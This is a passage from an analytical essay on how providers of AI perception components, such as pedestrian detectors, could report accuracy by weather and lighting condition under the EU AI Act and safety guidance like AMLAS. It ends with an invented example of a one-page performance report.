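Article 13 doesn't explicitly require an accuracy figure for each circumstance, so a provider might try to comply with one line: "Accuracy 95.6%. Fog, rain and darkness may reduce it." That line would fit both the detector from the first section, whose accuracy in fog was 0.55, and a detector that loses one percentage point in fog. But the article also requires the instructions to be complete and clear. The accuracy a deployer can expect depends on its own mix of weather, so a provider that had measured 0.55 in fog and wrote only "may reduce it" would struggle to defend its instructions as complete.

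None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption gives providers a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if a new version would perform better in conditions such as fog.

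Road vehicles are in a separate part of Annex I. EU authorities have to take the high-risk requirements into account when they write vehicle rules, but the requirements don't bind car makers directly. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same part and requires, by 2 August 2028, new machinery rules that reflect the Act's requirements.

The postponement was partly due to late technical standards. According to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the planned European standards on accuracy and robustness are meant to give a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. The draft accuracy standard, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers every sector and is to contain requirements and guidance. The German project for it, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*,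 started on 4 August 2026, two days after the original start date for the Annex III high-risk requirements. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counts 18 published standards from the European committee on AI and 35 under development.

These standards may well determine whether a provider can report just one figure and a list of warnings. If the accuracy standard requires only a metric and an overall level, most providers will probably report nothing more.

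### Robustness requirements and proofs

AMLAS comes closest to requiring performance by condition. One of its example robustness requirements is that a component must perform as required across the defined range of lighting. Suppose the required accuracy is 0.93. A component with an accuracy of 0.96 in daylight and 0.66 at dusk averages 0.93 if a tenth of the test images show dusk. It passes if the developer tests the whole range together, but fails if the developer tests each level of light separately.

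The guidance supports the second reading, because it calls for evidence demonstrating coverage of the relevant kinds of variation "and combinations thereof". It recommends testing more closely wherever a result looks odd. In one example, a network predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and rainfall. The network is safe at all but three of the tested values, so the developers gather more data around those three to find out exactly when it becomes unsafe.

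Hawkins and colleagues also want results in terms that mean something to a safety engineer. They warn that a proof that a model tolerates changes of less than 0.06 in every pixel reveals little about its robustness in rain. The haze formula from the section on building a profile makes the same point for fog. White haze at strength *ε* changes a black pixel by *ε*, so the proof covers haze only up to *ε* = 0.06. For a pedestrian at distance *d* and visibility *V*, this means

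$$1 - 0.05^{\,d/V} < 0.06 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.94}\,d \approx 48\,d$$

With the pedestrian 20 metres away, the proof applies only if visibility is above about 970 metres. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres, so the proof covers only the thinnest fog. The model may tolerate much thicker fog, but this proof is not evidence that it does.

Developers can cite the ISO/IEC 24029 series of standards on the robustness of neural networks. The first part, ISO/IEC (2021), surveys assessment methods, and the second, ISO/IEC (2023), explains how to select and apply formal verification. A draft third part covers statistical methods, which can explore a wider range of conditions than proofs. Because the published parts are a technical report and a methodology, a developer can follow them carefully and still have a fragile model, so a customer who reads "assessed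 according to ISO/IEC 24029" should ask for the results.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in cars. It deals with unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by an AI component's inadequate output, systematic errors or random hardware faults. It is a "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard.

### The limits of a reported figure

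COM2-3 concerns how developers measure performance. The wider system determines the required level, and the measurements should relate directly to that level. The Safety Critical Systems Club notes that accuracy, precision and recall are useful but can miss important behaviour. It recommends using an entirely independent data set for at least part of the measurement, to guard against shortcut learning.

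COM2-4 then requires developers to define the boundaries within which the measured performance applies. These depend on the data used for training and testing, and they are fuzzy. A combination of values can fall outside them even when each value is within its own range. In the Club's example, which uses a well-known set of iris flower measurements, a petal that is both very wide and very short would be within the range of each measurement, but no such petal exists in nature, so nobody should expect a sensible answer for it. The problem can be more dangerous for a car, which may meet real conditions that its test data lack, such as rainy nights when the data include only rainy days and dry nights.

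A related objective, COM2-5, requires an appropriate level of coverage. It suggests, for example, testing a pedestrian detector on images that should count as containing a pedestrian, images that might, and images that definitely should not. Images in the last group are easy to collect and reveal false alarms.

The Club says its objectives are not yet "proven through use", and it leaves users to justify what counts as "appropriate" for their system. SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) replaced the 2022 edition and has the same aim and intended readers.

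Adelard also wants requirements to state a range of inputs and an acceptable level of performance within it. That level can vary with the surroundings or the type of error. For software that looks for structural defects in images, for example, a nuclear operator might require better performance on large defects than on small ones, and accept more false alarms than misses.

A good score on a held-out split would not meet such a requirement because, in Adelard's words, it "does not provide evidence that the model will behave as intended when deployed". This is especially serious in a nuclear plant, where operators may rely on a safety function most during faults, which make up a tiny fraction of the recorded data. An excellent point figure from ordinary operation could therefore contain almost no information about how the component performs during faults.

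Adelard concludes that nobody can currently show AI components to be as reliable as conventional technology. It therefore expects most of the safety argument to depend on the surrounding system, which must tolerate the component's failures or detect them in time.

### Performance after release

Most of these documents concern evidence that developers gather before release. André and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires confidence intervals in applications for approval of medical devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommended separate results for relevant subgroups of patients. A device maker that followed this advice would produce something close to a performance profile.

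The FDA has been more tentative about performance in use. In September 2025 it requested public comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, including how to detect when changes in patients, clinical practice or input data make it worse. The request created no new duties. The sepsis alarm in Michigan shows why such measurements matter, since it took an outside team to discover how far performance there fell below the supplier's figures.

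AMLAS requires developers to monitor the assumptions behind their tests. For example, if they tested a pedestrian detector only in daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Developers can build this check only if somebody recorded the tested range of light in usable units.

Hawkins and colleagues mention the model's own confidence as another possible signal. Adelard advises against relying on confidence values in operation, because there is little evidence of how they relate to the chance that the model is right. The two positions are compatible if the developer has measured how often the detector is right at each confidence level in each condition. Otherwise, it is safer to follow Adelard's advice.

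According to Adelard, any change to the training data or training process probably requires complete revalidation, because even the order of the training data can significantly affect the model. A performance report should therefore name the exact version it describes and expire when the developer retrains the model.

### An example of a one-page report

The following invented report combines the strictest requirements from these sources. It describes a pedestrian detector that a car may rely on only under the permitted conditions.

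| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Component | Pedestrian detector, version 3.2, tested with the car's own camera and processor |
| Task | Find people 10 to 50 metres ahead who are at least half visible |
| Metrics | Recall and false alarm rate, at a confidence threshold fixed before the test |
| Requirement in each condition | Recall of at least 0.85 and a false alarm rate of at most 3%, with the whole 95% interval on the right side of each limit |
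| Test data | Real recordings by a team separate from the developers, with one pedestrian or one empty scene per recording |
| Operational profile | Share of pedestrians in each condition, from one year of fleet records |
| Expected recall in permitted conditions | 0.927 (0.920–0.935) |
| Untested conditions | Snow, low sun, dirty lens, and rain, fog or darkness beyond the ranges below; together 3% of pedestrians |
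| Outside permitted conditions | The car warns the driver and does not rely on the detector |
| Expiry | Any retraining, or any change of camera or image processing |

| Condition and severity range | Pedestrians found | Recall (95% interval) | False alarms in empty scenes (95% interval) | Share of pedestrians | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear day, visibility over 1 km | 1,900 of 2,000 | 0.950 (0.940–0.959) | 40 of 4,000 (0.7–1.4%) | 55% | Permitted |
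| Day, rain of 1–10 mm per hour | 1,080 of 1,200 | 0.900 (0.882–0.916) | 30 of 2,000 (1.1–2.1%) | 15% | Permitted |
| Dry night, 5–50 lux | 1,056 of 1,200 | 0.880 (0.860–0.897) | 36 of 2,000 (1.3–2.5%) | 18% | Permitted |
| Night, 5–50 lux, rain of 1–10 mm per hour | 486 of 600 | 0.810 (0.777–0.839) | 30 of 1,000 (2.1–4.3%) | 7% | Not permitted |
| Day, fog, visibility 100–200 m | 255 of 300 | 0.850 (0.805–0.886) | 15 of 500 (1.8–4.9%) | 2% | Not permitted, undecided |

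The table includes the fourth row because AMLAS calls for evidence on combinations of conditions. The detector passes in rain and passes at night, but it fails on rainy nights. If the table had only separate rows for rain and darkness, the car maker would probably have permitted the detector's use on rainy nights. The severity ranges meet COM2-4, and the list of untested conditions covers part of what Article 13 requires on foreseeable circumstances.

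Readers can use the shares of use to calculate how much the untested conditions could affect overall recall. The sum of recall over the five tested conditions, weighted by share, is 0.890. The remaining 3% of pedestrians can add between 0 and 0.03. If the car relied on the detector everywhere, the detector's overall recall would therefore be between 0.890 and 0.920, apart from sampling error and errors in the shares.

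The single page should have an annex that shows how recall changes within each range, because rain of 1 mm per hour is very different from 10 mm per hour. The annex should also give results for children and wheelchair users. The page alone would not satisfy Article 13, because the instructions must also cover matters such as human oversight, hardware and maintenance.

### Cost, disclosure and false completeness

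The report above needs 5,300 recordings with a pedestrian and 9,500 without. Labelling them at two minutes each would take about 490 hours, and waiting for the right kind of fog could easily take longer. The Safety Critical Systems Club concedes that an independent data set can raise costs significantly. Adelard adds that repeating the justification after every change may be feasible only for systems that rarely change. This is a serious objection for a small supplier that retrains its model every month.

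Testers can reuse labelled recordings, so testing a second version of the detector costs little more than the computing time. The model will gradually become tuned to the test unless the testers keep the recordings from the developers and regularly add new ones. A supplier can also save money by permitting the detector's use in fewer conditions. If it can't afford to test in fog, it can state that the detector isn't for use in fog.

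The effort can also vary with the danger, so an app that counts garden birds doesn't need 14,800 recordings. Hawkins and colleagues want the independence of testing to be proportionate to how critical the model is, and the Club accepts that developers may treat an objective superficially if they can justify it with evidence.

Suppliers may also object to disclosure because a rival could quote the 0.81 for rainy nights in its advertising, or an injured pedestrian's lawyer could quote it in court. But Article 13 requires providers to inform deployers, not to publish the figures, and the report contains no images or details of the model. Withholding the figures doesn't remove the legal risk either. After the crashes in poor visibility, the US road safety regulator asked Tesla for its detection distances in fog and glare. Some entries should be confidential, such as the exact brightness at which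 a lamp blinds the camera, because an attacker could use them.

The commercial worry is harder to answer, because the first supplier to publish a figure for rainy nights will look worse than a competitor that advertises 95% accuracy and never tested at night. Voluntary guidance does nothing about this, but a standard that requires every supplier to report performance under the same conditions would. This is a good reason to include performance by condition in the European accuracy standard while it is still a draft.

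The last objection is that a neat table looks complete when it isn't. Results for five conditions, with intervals to three decimal places, may inspire more trust than one rough figure, even though tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Adelard points out that AI components can fail far from the edge cases where engineers would expect trouble. For example, one model misread a truck in light haze but not in slightly thicker haze.

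Listing the untested conditions and their share of use helps against this. A single figure has the same gaps but doesn't show them. However, the 3% in the example would be too low if the fleet records had no category for a condition such as smoke from a stubble fire. AMLAS requires developers to log erroneous outputs during operation. They can review this log for conditions missing from the table and add any they find to each new edition of the report.
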